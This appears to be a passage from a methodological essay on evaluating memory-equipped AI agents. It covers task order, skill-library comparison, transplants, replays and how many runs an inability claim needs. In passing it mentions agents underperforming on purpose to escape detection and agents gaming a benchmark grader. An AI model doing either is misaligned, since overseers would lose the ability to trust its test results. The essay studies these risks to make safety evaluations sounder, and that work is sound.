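|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | +5.6 | −3.9 | +0.9 | 4, 3, 2 |
| SkillBoost | −0.2 | +5.9 | +0.6 | 4, 3, 5 |
| Consolidated Memory | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.4 | – |

Each method performs best in one of the three orders. A researcher who tested only the original order would have recommended SkillOpt, which did worse than storing nothing when the same episodes were run in reverse order.

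Test noise is probably too small to explain this. When the researchers tested one SkillBoost snapshot 50 times on each of two episodes, its gains had standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.5 points. But they report no repeated learning runs in the same order. They fixed the random seeds, which makes the simulated market repeatable, but a hosted model can still give different answers. A second SkillOpt run in the original order might not have gained 5.6 points, so SkillOpt's 9.5-point swing mixes the effect of order with chance during learning.

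The length of the stream may explain much of the contrast with Xiong and Tan's results. When an agent learns from only five episodes, each one strongly affects what it stores, and the agent has little time to correct an early mistake. In a stream of 120 tasks, many offer similar lessons, so an agent that misses a lesson once has other chances to learn it.

### Why ignoring order doesn't remove its effect

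A designer might try to remove the effect of order by making the memory update in a way that ignores it. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, describe an agent with an update rule of this kind. For each stored fact, the agent counts the tasks on which the model saw the fact ($n$) and how many of those tasks succeeded ($h$). When it searches its memory, it favours relevant facts with a high value of

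$$C = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

One success and one failure give a fact a value of 1/2 in either order. For a skill, the agent moves the score part of the way towards each new outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). If a skill starts at 0.5 and moves halfway each time, a success followed by a failure leaves it at 0.375, while a failure followed by a success leaves it at 0.625. Unlike the rule for facts, the rule for skills therefore gives more weight to recent outcomes.

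Task order matters even for an agent that uses only the counting rule. The rule gives the same value for the same successes and failures in any order, but task order can change which tasks the agent solves. Suppose the agent stores a fact during task A that it needs to solve task B. If A comes first, the agent retrieves the fact, solves B and raises the fact's value to 2/3. If B comes first, the agent fails B because it hasn't stored the fact yet. It then stores the fact during A with a value of 1/2, perhaps alongside a discouraging lesson from the failure.

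### Rare tasks

Changing which tasks a stream contains can matter more than changing their order. Some evidence comes from another part of *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, in which the streams contain different episodes. The agent learned from two episodes of one kind of market and then three of other kinds, and the researchers measured whether its performance on the first kind fell during those last three episodes.

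Performance fell in 21% of cases with SkillOpt and 24% with an agent that stored nothing. But the average fall was larger with SkillOpt, at 5.6 points compared with 3.1. In the worst tenth of cases, the average losses were 12.7 and 7.5 points, respectively. A few histories accounted for most of the losses. These results don't show whether the episodes in those histories or chance during learning caused the large losses.

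A rare task could have a large effect. Suppose the office agent from earlier handles 500 tasks per run, and about one task in a thousand involves a locked spreadsheet whose owner has forgotten the password. Each time, the agent has an even chance of working out how to remove the password and saving a script that does so. The script would raise its score on a security test by 30 points.

A stream of 500 tasks has a 39% chance of containing at least one locked spreadsheet. An evaluator who draws one stream and repeats it ten times has a 61% chance of drawing a stream without one. No run then acquires the script, even if the tasks are shuffled, and the ten agents look reassuringly alike.

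If ten runs used ten new streams, at least one would acquire the script 92% of the time, compared with 39% for ten runs on a single stream. Across new streams, the final scores in this example have a standard deviation of 12.5 pp. The standard deviation due to the stream, $\omega$, is 8.5 pp, and that due to chance within a stream, $\tau$, is 9.1 pp. Task order contributes nothing, because the agent can learn from the spreadsheet wherever it comes in the list.

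Real agents may need to encounter tasks in a certain order as well. An agent that has already saved a script for opening spreadsheet files might be more likely to solve the password problem, so the rare task would help only if it came late enough. Evaluators who can guess which tasks would teach a dangerous skill can put them into every stream, in an order that makes learning easy. For the tasks they can't guess, they have to draw many different streams.

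## Comparing the memories and skills themselves

The password script would be easy to notice, because it raises the agent's score on the security test by 30 points. Other differences between runs can leave the score unchanged. Suppose the agent in one run learns to open locked spreadsheets and the agent in another learns to merge customer lists. If each skill helps with the same number of test tasks, the two agents score the same, but the claim that the agent can't open locked spreadsheets is false for one of them. To find this, an evaluator has to compare what the agents have stored and what they can do with it.

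### Two libraries of five skills

Here are two made-up skill libraries from two runs of the office agent:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter the month first on the report page | Report dates follow the US format |
| 2 | Export the whole table before sorting it | The page sorts only visible rows, so download everything first |
| 3 | Script that counts returns per product | Script that counts returns per product |
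| 4 | Script that removes a spreadsheet's password | Script that merges two customer lists |
| 5 | Template for refund emails | Checklist for late deliveries |

The *Jaccard index*, a common measure of overlap, is the number of items two collections share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. The libraries share one skill out of nine if only identical wording counts, and three out of seven if skills with the same meaning count as one, because the first two pairs then match as well.

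The evaluator then runs both counting scripts on the same tables. The totals differ whenever a table includes cancelled returns, because only run A's script leaves those out. So the scripts are different skills with the same description, and the overlap falls to two out of eight.

An evaluator can also ignore the libraries and compare the tasks each agent can solve. Suppose the evaluator repeats each of ten test tasks often enough to average out the test noise. Agent A reliably solves tasks 1 to 6, and agent B solves tasks 1 to 4, 7 and 8. Both score 60%, and of the eight tasks that at least one of them solves, they share four. But an agent with an empty memory also solves tasks 1 to 3. Excluding those three, the agents share only one of the remaining five.

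| What the evaluator compares | Shared | Different items in total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the skills | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Meaning of the skills | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| Behaviour of the skills when executed | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Tasks solved | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Tasks solved only with memory | 1 | 5 | 20% |

An inability claim about locked spreadsheets depends on whether any run has a working script for opening them, not on any of these percentages. Overlap still helps an evaluator judge how much another run might add. If ten libraries contain nearly the same skills, an eleventh will probably add few new ones, although it could contain a rare skill.

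Comparing behaviour is harder when a skill consists of written advice, because the model may not follow it. The evaluator has to give the agent the advice, let it act several times, and group the results by what they accomplish. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended questions and had a language model group those that would be equally useful to a user. Across six models and five memory designs, giving the model a memory of past conversations reduced the number of groups by 25% on average. They compared answers with and without memory, but an evaluator could use the same method to compare the memories of two runs.

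### Why wording is a poor guide

The strictest comparison is byte by byte. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) counted a revised skill as a new best version only if it scored higher and its text had changed, because an unchanged skill can score higher by luck. Only 55 of 388 revisions qualified. This is a sensible way to rule out noise, but it would treat two skills that differ only by a comma as different.

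Comparing meanings automatically is also unreliable. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents build up skills over 100 ordered tasks in each of five fields. To check that later tasks call for the same skills as earlier ones, the researchers had a language model list the skills each task requires. They then searched 240,065 pairs of these skills for equivalents, both by comparing embeddings of the skills' names and descriptions and by asking a second language model, Gemma-3-12B, whether the two skills involve the same operation.

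The embeddings identified 249 equivalent pairs and Gemma identified 876. The Jaccard index between the two sets was 0.18, which means they had only about 170 pairs in common. Two examples show how similar wording can mislead in either direction:

| Pair of skills | Embedding similarity | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling several documents / synthesizing evidence from several documents | 0.589 | 0.95 |
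| Reading JSON files / reading JSONL files | 0.930 | 0.30 |

The names JSON and JSONL differ by one letter, but a JSONL file holds a separate record on each line, so a script written for ordinary JSON will usually fail on it. An evaluator who relied on the embeddings would treat skills for the two formats as one skill and could miss a capability that only one run has.

Gemma's scores aren't ground truth either. Reconciling documents that disagree is arguably a different task from combining their evidence. Guan and colleagues couldn't settle such cases by running the skills, because the skills described what tasks require and weren't written by agents. However, an evaluator who has scripts from two runs can execute both.

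### Stored skills that the agent never uses

A skill affects an agent's behaviour only if the model receives it at the right time. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded how often this happened for an agent that handles requests from simulated shop customers, such as returns and exchanges. A separate agent edits this agent's memory after studying its failures on 16 training tasks. The memory includes skills and the rules that decide when to show each skill to the model.

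They ran this process three times (runs A, B and C) and tested the resulting memories on 86 other tasks, with four attempts at each. The setup differed between runs. Run A used a different version of the editing agent from runs B and C, and run C was the only one in which edits were accepted or rejected during the run.

| Memory | Success rate | Tasks on which the agent used its memory |
|---|---|---|
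| Starting memory | 54.1% | 0 of 86 |
| Run A, round 1 | 63.1% | 83 of 86 |
| Run A, round 2 | 66.0% | 78 of 86 |
| Run B, round 2 | 64.8% | 86 of 86 |
| Run B, round 4 | 57.9% | 0 of 86 |
| Run C, first accepted version | 64.5% | 84 of 86 |
| Run C, second accepted version | 71.5% | 84 of 86 |

With run B's round-2 memory, the agent used stored skills 18.5 times per attempt. With the same run's round-4 memory, it never used any. Yu and colleagues trace this to a broken link between the skills and the events that should trigger their use. The success rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than with the starting memory, a difference small enough to be noise.

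That score alone would suggest that run B had learned almost nothing, even though its library might suggest that it had learned a lot. For an inability claim, it is safer here to rely on the library, because a later edit could fix the broken link and make every stored skill available at once. Evaluators should therefore test unused skills by giving them to the model directly.

How an agent uses a skill library can matter more than what the library contains, so comparing libraries can miss differences in performance. In a further experiment on the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues gave two versions of the agent ten byte-identical skills. One version supplied the matching skill whenever the agent was about to change a customer's order, and it succeeded in 83.6% of attempts. The other showed the model the skills for all the tools on every turn and let it choose, and it succeeded in 65.6%.

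Large libraries can also contain many entries that agents rarely use. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o accumulated more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less often.

When an agent fails despite having a relevant memory, an evaluator can find out why. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes a test that first gives the model the correct stored item and then the original event behind it. If the stored item is enough, the agent had failed to retrieve it. If only the original event helps, the agent had recorded the event poorly. If neither helps, the model can't use the information even when given it.

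### What thirteen identical agents wrote down

Very few studies compare the contents of memories across identical runs. Ye and colleagues write that early randomness leads to "substantially different memory states across runs", but they measured scores. The Haversine lessons fit their description. *Skill1* (2026) lists the development of the skill library among the things that the random seed affects, and reports scores for three seeds. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* reports how many edits SkillOpt accepted when the episodes came in different orders, but these counts don't show whether the edits were the same.

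The only direct comparison seems to be by Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*. They placed 13 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on identical copies of a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Each agent could move, jump and throw things, and had no assigned task. Every hour for 30 hours, the researchers reset the island and the agent's context but kept its memory files. A language model then listed the techniques each agent had recorded.

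Twelve of the 13 agents recorded how to combine jumping and moving to climb onto platforms, and the thirteenth never got onto one. Seven recorded that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, although another passage in the paper gives the number that discovered this as six. With either number, 42 of the 78 possible pairs of agents (54%) differ on the throwing technique, compared with only 12 pairs (15%) on the climbing technique.

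The island's designers didn't know the mid-jump throw was possible, so it is a useful, harmless stand-in for the kind of capability evaluators worry about, one nobody thought to look for. A developer who did a single run would have had about an even chance of missing it. But agents that choose their own activities probably diverge more than agents working through a fixed list of tasks, so that figure isn't a good estimate for an office assistant.

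Agents didn't always use a technique well just because they had it in memory. The island starts with 12 blocks, and an agent can make more by throwing the rock hard. Agent 7 had recorded this but was still among the weakest tower builders, because it had also recorded the false belief that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead.

### Does a shared model lead to the same skills?

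The climbing technique suggests that it might, but the agents also shared an island on which climbing was an obvious thing to try.

Yu and colleagues' findings suggest that much of the similarity comes from the tasks. Their two editing agents shared no code, yet both responded to the same 16 training tasks with similar repairs, including a record of whether the customer had authorized a request. The researchers conclude that the failures determine what the process learns, though they looked for shared components in the best memories and didn't measure the overlap.

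Liu and colleagues used three models to revise spreadsheet skills. When the model revising the skill had access to failed attempts, test scores rose by 25 to 40 percentage points with every model. When it had only successes, the changes ranged from −2.5 to +8.2 points. Zeng and colleagues found that an agent could get gains about as large as the larger ones here by writing plain values to suit the benchmark's grader. All three models may have found this method, but similar gains alone aren't enough to confirm it.

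To isolate the effect of the model, researchers would need to run at least two models several times each on the same tasks. They could then check whether two skill libraries from the same model overlap more than two libraries from different models do. Nobody appears to have done this for skills.

Such a study would also need a baseline for chance, since a skill that appears in 90% of runs will appear in both runs of most pairs by chance alone. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) handled a similar problem well in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran a simulated society of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point and recorded which pairs stayed in regular contact. Because some agents are more sociable than others, the researchers compared the results with random pairings in which each agent kept the same number of lasting partners.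 Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as in the random pairings. The same method would work for skills, with skill libraries in place of simulated societies.

### Transplants

Comparing libraries can show that two runs differ, but it doesn't show which stored item causes a difference in ability. A *transplant* tests this by giving a fresh agent all or part of another run's stored state.

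Suppose run A can open locked spreadsheets and run B can't. An evaluator gives one fresh agent all of A's stored state and another all of B's, then tests both repeatedly. Since the model and the rest of the setup are identical, each fresh agent should perform like the run its state came from. If it doesn't, the difference came from something outside the stored state, such as a file left in the working environment. The evaluator can then copy a single skill from A into a fresh agent to see whether that skill alone is enough to open the spreadsheets.

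In their simulated society, where each agent has a fixed written persona as well as a memory, Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and 20 other agents. On a set of personality tests, the recipients moved about 60% of the way towards the donor, even though they kept their own personas. The researchers also restarted a world after two agents had exchanged memories and recent conversations, and the agents began to behave like their donors from the next turn. Memory clearly had a large effect, although all the swaps involved the same unusual agent and the tests measured personality rather than skill.

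A transplant needs a control, because almost any memory may change how an agent works. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that received notes from earlier related tasks, notes from unrelated tasks, or no notes. For two of the models, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, related and unrelated notes led to similar final gains over no notes. An evaluator who compared only related notes with no notes would have wrongly credited the gain to the notes' content.

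The recipient should also not write new memories during the test. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent that received memories from a different user's tasks and kept updating them ended up performing about as well as an agent that built its memory from scratch. The updates may have hidden any difference the transplanted memories made at first.

In the reverse experiment, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of making new blocks from one agent's memory. The average number of five-block towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, the most that the 12 starting blocks allow, and its scores on three other goals didn't change. They deleted another agent's notes on the mid-jump throw, and the time it needed to land a block on the island's highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The researchers chose which agents to edit and tested each version only five times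 per goal, but these effects are too large to dismiss as noise.

Deletion can miss a cause when the library contains duplicates. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one memory three times, leaving out its five procedure skills, its two other skills, or only its largest skill. None of these deletions had a clear effect on the success rate. An evaluator tracing a dangerous skill should therefore both delete it, to test whether the agent needs it, and transplant it, to test whether it is enough on its own.

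### Replays

A transplant can show which stored item matters, but not when a run became likely to acquire it. An evaluator can find that point with a *replay*, which starts several new runs from one snapshot of the original run, each with new random draws. The evaluator repeats this with snapshots from different times and looks for the point after which the outcome stops varying between runs.

Suppose a run of 500 tasks ends with the password script. The evaluator does ten replays from each of five snapshots, all with the same remaining tasks:

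| Snapshot taken after task | Replays that end with the script |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 200 | 2 of 10 |
| 300 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 | 10 of 10 |

These invented results suggest that a decisive event happened between tasks 200 and 300. The evaluator can take more snapshots from that stretch to narrow down when it happened, then delete a suspected memory and replay again. Each replay must also restore the files and websites the agent was using, and replays from early snapshots take almost as much computing as new runs.

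The rise from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10 is expected, because the evaluator chose a run that ended with the script. When the chance rises is more informative. If it stays low until the agent writes the script, the discovery was probably a single piece of luck. If it rises earlier, something the agent had already stored made the discovery more likely.

Biologists have used replays to distinguish between these explanations. *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports on 12 populations of bacteria descended from the same ancestor. The bacteria lived on glucose in a liquid that also contained citrate, which this species normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population had evolved the ability to use citrate.

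The researchers had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could restart that population from different points in its history. No citrate users appeared among trillions of cells from the original ancestor or from samples taken during the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability. The researchers concluded that an earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the ability easier to evolve. Similarly, an ordinary script for reading spreadsheet files could later make it easier for an AI agent to write one that removes passwords.

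No one seems to have traced an agent's skills with a series of replays like this. The tools exist, since the software behind Cloos and colleagues' island can save and resume both the agents and their world.

A replay can't show the variation that arose before its snapshot. If $S_t$ is the stored state after task $t$ and $Q$ is the true quality at the end of the run, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S_t)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S_t]\right).$$

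The first term is the variation that arises after task $t$, averaged over all the stored states a run could have by then. Replays from one snapshot estimate this variation for only one of those states. The second term is the variation due to what happened before task $t$, which replays from one snapshot can't measure because they all share the same past.

In the invented example, nine of ten replays from task 300 end with the script, although only about one in ten new runs would. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a developer replays a run that never came close to the script, all ten replays may end without it and seem to confirm one another. The developer has to start new runs from the beginning to see how often other histories lead to the script.

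## How many runs an inability claim needs

Even several new runs can miss a skill that a setup often produces. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early learning agent that plays Minecraft using GPT-4 and saves each working program as a skill. Players start with wooden tools and work up through stone and iron to diamond. The agent made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three of its runs, but it made a diamond tool in only one, after 102 of the 160 rounds of prompting allowed. The runs differed even though the researchers set the temperature to zero for everything except choosing the next goal, where it was 0.1.

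If the true rate is one in three, a single run misses the diamond tool two times in three, and three runs all miss it 30% of the time. The chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $(2/3)^n$, which first drops below 5% at eight runs. The true rate could also be very different, because one success in three runs is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 90%.

When Voyager chose its own goals, it made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and a version without its skill library made none in three. This is poor evidence that the library helped, because if both versions were equally likely to succeed, the single success would come from the version with the library half the time. In a separate experiment, the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and was told to make a diamond pickaxe. The version without the library succeeded in two of three attempts, within 50 rounds. A claim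 that this version "can't make diamond tools" would therefore depend on what the evaluator asked it to do.

### Stating the claim exactly

An exact claim about the office agent from earlier might be that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of runs of this setup reach a true score of 40% or more on the security test at any point, when each run gets a new stream of 500 office tasks.

In the earlier notation, where $Q(S_t)$ is the true score after task $t$, a run crosses the threshold $c$ if

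$$\max_{0 \le t \le T} Q(S_t) \ge c,$$

and $p$ is the probability that a new run does so. The claim is that $p \le p_0$, where here $c$ is 40%, $T$ is 500 and $p_0$ is 5%.

Changing any of these parts changes the claim. An agent that stays below 40% for 500 tasks may cross that threshold at task 800. A claim about one fixed task stream doesn't cover other streams, and Ye and colleagues found that shuffling the tasks could change an agent's score by several points. The share $p_0$ must be above zero, because no finite number of runs can rule out a very rare crossing. How small it should be depends partly on how many agents the developer deploys.

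The 95% means that if more than 5% of runs would cross, an evaluation of this kind would wrongly support the claim at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

A published result of zero successes is often hard to turn into a claim like this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google, in its Gemini report, allowed between 5 and 30 depending on the task. None of these counts is a number of independent trials, so an evaluator can't put them directly into the formulas below.

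### When no run crosses

Suppose an evaluator does $n$ independent runs and none crosses. If each run crosses with probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator can rule out every value of $p$ for which the result would have had a chance below 5%. The largest value that remains is the upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

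The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It works well for 20 or more runs but is useless for one or two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the formal version of this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Runs, none crossing | Share of runs that could still cross |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
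| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single run is almost no evidence about the share of runs that cross the threshold. Papers that repeat their runs at all usually do three, which is too few to show that most runs stay below it. Zeng and colleagues did eight runs for most setups, but even if none of them crossed, the crossing rate could still be as high as 31%.

Very low rates are impractical to demonstrate, because showing that at most one run in a thousand crosses would take 2,995 clean runs. Kaur argues that for sufficiently rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence. In a safety case, that evidence could be the safeguards of a control argument. Kaur also stresses that a large sample is not enough, because the test conditions must resemble deployment.

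A small number of trials can still support a modest claim if the evaluator sets the tolerance in advance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation method on 20 components and found no false alarms. The upper limit on the false alarm rate was 13.9%, below the 20% the researchers had chosen beforehand, so the method passed. They add that the result doesn't cover kinds of components they didn't sample.

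Evaluators also have to count only independent results. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran coding agents' solutions under restricted conditions, and none lost its passing verdict. For the solutions that the restrictions could have affected, the upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95% if every solution counts as independent. If only the 25 tasks behind those solutions are independent, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. Likewise, an evaluator who tests 59 memory snapshots from 25 runs has only 25 independent runs.

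### Wilks's limits and the number 59

The number 59 is well known in nuclear safety, where engineers simulate an accident many times with slightly different inputs to show that some quantity, such as a temperature, will stay below a limit. They often use a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. According to Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, Germany's nuclear safety institute brought the method into the field in the early 1990s.

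To apply it to agents, an evaluator records the highest true score that each run reaches. Let $x$ be the score that 95% of all possible runs stay at or below. The probability that 59 runs all stay at or below $x$ is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. With 58 runs the probability is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence. With 59 runs, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the best run scored above $x$, so at most 5% of possible runs would beat that run's score.

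This uses the same arithmetic as the zero-crossings bound but doesn't require a threshold in advance. If the best of 59 runs scores 31%, the result supports a claim for any threshold above 31%, including one the developer and a regulator agree on later. The method also requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The disadvantage is that the best of 59 runs is usually well above the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tried the method on values from a bell curve, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The limit from 59 trials was 2.31, about 41% too high. A developer could therefore fail to support a true inability claim.

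The highest score also varies a lot between sets of runs. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai object that repeating the procedure often gives a higher limit. If no two scores are equal, a second set of 59 runs will have a higher maximum half the time. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) instead proposes a sign test, which counts how many results fall below a fixed limit.

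Counting makes the evidence easier to interpret, but the result still depends on luck. If 2% of a setup's runs cross, there is a 30% chance that none of 59 runs will. Two evaluators who each ran that setup 59 times would reach opposite verdicts 42% of the time.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports tests in which a robot skill had to succeed in at least 95 of 100 episodes with no safety aborts. Five of the 12 skills that met the success requirement failed because of aborts. One version of a skill for placing a phone on a stand passed with no aborts, while another failed with one. After testing some borderline skills on 300 more layouts, the researchers concluded that the failure was probably bad luck.

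### Allowing one crossing

An evaluator can reduce the influence of bad luck by doing more runs and allowing one crossing. The number of runs must be large enough that, if 5% of runs cross, the chance of seeing zero or one crossing is at most 5%:

$$0.95^n + n \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{n-1} \le 0.05.$$

The smallest such number is 93. In Wilks's method, this means using the second-highest score as the limit. Allowing two crossings takes 124 runs.

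The extra runs help developers whose agents rarely cross. If the true rate is 1%, the claim that at most 5% of runs cross is true. A developer would succeed in supporting it 55% of the time with 59 runs and no crossings allowed, 76% with 93 runs and one allowed, and 87% with 124 runs and two allowed. Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, similarly advises using a higher-order version of Wilks's method, because the limit based on the highest value fluctuates so much.

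The developer must choose the number of runs and the number of crossings allowed before starting. Suppose a developer plans 59 runs, sees one crossing and then adds 34 more to reach 93. If 5% of runs cross, a developer who does this would wrongly support the claim 7.5% of the time, because adding runs gives a second chance to pass.

If a crossing is confirmed, the developer can use the 93 runs to claim that crossings are rare, but not that they never happen. A low rate may not be good enough if one agent with the capability could cause a catastrophe.

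### Tests that miss crossings

So far the calculations have assumed that the evaluator notices every crossing. If a test detects a crossing with probability $d$, the probability that a run produces a detected crossing is $dp$, and the upper limit becomes

$$p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d}.$$

If a test detects 80% of crossings, the crossing rate could still be as high as 6.2% after 59 clean runs. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 74 clean runs, or 119 if the test detects only half of the crossings.

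Repeating the test helps when misses come from random noise. If noise alone makes the test miss 20% of crossings, two independent tests of each snapshot would miss 4%, and 61 runs would be enough. But if the agent fails because it never retrieves the relevant skill or because it underperforms on purpose, the second test will probably miss the crossing too. Repeating the test also can't detect a crossing that happens and disappears between two snapshots.

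The evaluator therefore needs evidence for the value of $d$. The evaluator can, for example, give 20 fresh agents a working version of a harmless but similarly difficult skill, hide it among their other memories and see how many of the agents the test identifies. If the test identifies all 20, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of such agents. With $d = 0.86$, the main claim needs 69 runs. Because either step could go wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. The planted skill also has to resemble the ones agents would write themselves.

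Developers can instead make crossings more likely during testing. Kaur points out that the value of a negative result depends on how differently dangerous and safe systems behave in the test. Suppose a procedure would bring out harm in 90% of attempts on a dangerous system but 10% on a safe one. One attempt that brings out no harm is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a passive benchmark where the dangerous system gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%.

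For agents with memory, an evaluator could fill the streams with tasks that are likely to teach the skill. If at least half of the runs on such streams would cross, five runs would all be clean at most about 3% of the time. An evaluator who sees five clean runs could therefore conclude that fewer than half cross even under those conditions. To make a claim about ordinary streams, the developer would need to argue that they teach the skill much less often. That argument may be convincing, but it depends on knowledge of the tasks that the five runs alone can't supply.

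### Using the distance from the threshold

Counting only how many runs cross the threshold ignores how close the other runs came. With a 40% threshold, a run that peaks at 20% and one that peaks at 39% both count as clean, though the first is more reassuring. If the scores follow a bell curve, an evaluator can use their distance from the threshold and will need far fewer runs.

The method calculates an upper *tolerance limit*, a score that a stated share of runs should stay below with a stated confidence. If $\bar{Y}$ is the average score across runs and $s$ is the standard deviation, the limit is

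$$\bar{Y} + ks.$$

The factor $k$ depends on the number of runs, the share and the confidence. For 95% of runs and 95% confidence, known as 95/95, it is

$$k = \frac{t_{n-1,\,0.95}(1.645\sqrt{n})}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the numerator is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and the number in parentheses is its noncentrality parameter. In practice, evaluators look the factor up. The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists 7.655 for three measurements and 5.145 for four.

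Suppose the runs average 20% with a standard deviation of 3 pp, and the threshold is 40%:

| Runs | Factor $k$ | Upper limit | Below 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.66 | 43.0% | No |
| 4 | 5.15 | 35.4% | Yes |
| 8 | 3.19 | 29.6% | Yes |
| 20 | 2.40 | 27.2% | Yes |

Three runs do not support the inability claim, even though their average is more than six standard deviations below the threshold. The required factor is so large because a standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be far too small. If the evaluator knew that the true standard deviation was 3 pp, the factor for three runs would be only 2.59.

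Four runs pass in this example, but a developer shouldn't plan on four, because the observed average and standard deviation vary from one set of runs to the next. If the true average is 20% and the true standard deviation is 3 percentage points, three runs would pass about half the time, four runs a little over 80% of the time, and eight runs almost always. To support the same claim by counting, the developer would need 59 runs.

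Each run's score should be the highest it reaches, since the claim covers every point in the run. Test noise left in the scores usually increases the standard deviation and the limit, so the error is on the cautious side.

### When the margin misleads

That calculation depends mostly on assuming that scores follow a bell curve, which poorly describes some of the ways agents learn. Suppose 90% of runs score around 20%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, while the other 10% discover a trick that raises their score to around 50%. About 10% of runs then reach 40%, so the claim that at most 5% do is false.

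Eight runs would include no discovery 43% of the time. The evaluator would then see eight scores near 20%, calculate a limit of about 30% and support the false claim. The method was supposed to limit this mistake to at most 5% of cases. If one run does include the discovery, the limit rises to nearly 60% and the claim fails. But the evaluator could have rejected the claim just by counting the runs that crossed the threshold, so the margin adds nothing when discoveries are sudden.

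Many of Zeng and colleagues' score distributions have several peaks, which would fit this picture. But the plots are weaker evidence than they look, because they resample the results of only 8 or 16 runs. When repeated tests of the same snapshot give similar scores, each run can produce its own peak, even if a thousand runs would form a smooth curve. With so few runs, a developer also can't show that the curve is smooth.

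The method can also fail when scores have only one peak. Blatman and colleagues tested it on simulated measurements from a skewed distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. The method should have underestimated the risk at most 5% of the time, but it did so 17% of the time with 10 measurements and 25% with 30. More data made it worse because the estimated uncertainty shrank while the calculation was still based on the wrong distribution shape.

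Some inequalities give a limit without assuming a bell curve. The most general one that Blatman and colleagues consider says that, for a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Y$, the share of values at or above $c$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma_Y}\right)^2}$$

when $c$ is above the mean. With a mean of 20%, a standard deviation of 3 pp and a threshold of 40%, the limit is 2.2%. That looks ideal, but it needs the true mean and standard deviation. In the discovery example, those are 23% and 9.5 pp, which give a correct limit of 24%. An evaluator whose eight runs all missed the discovery would put in values near 20% and 3 pp and get about 2%. No formula can recover a discovery that left no trace in the data.

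The margin method is therefore most useful when the capability grows in small steps and partial progress raises the score. Before relying on it, an evaluator could check the scores at successive snapshots for sudden jumps. A jump on any of the proxy tasks would be a good reason to count crossings instead. The method is least useful when every run scores zero, because the calculated limit is then zero however many runs there were.

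### Counting earlier evidence

Developers rarely start with no information, and *Bayesian* statistics gives a way to include what they already know. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible crossing rate before the new runs, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after $n$ clean runs the probability that the rate is above 5% is

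$$0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

This falls below 5% at 58 runs, almost the same as before.

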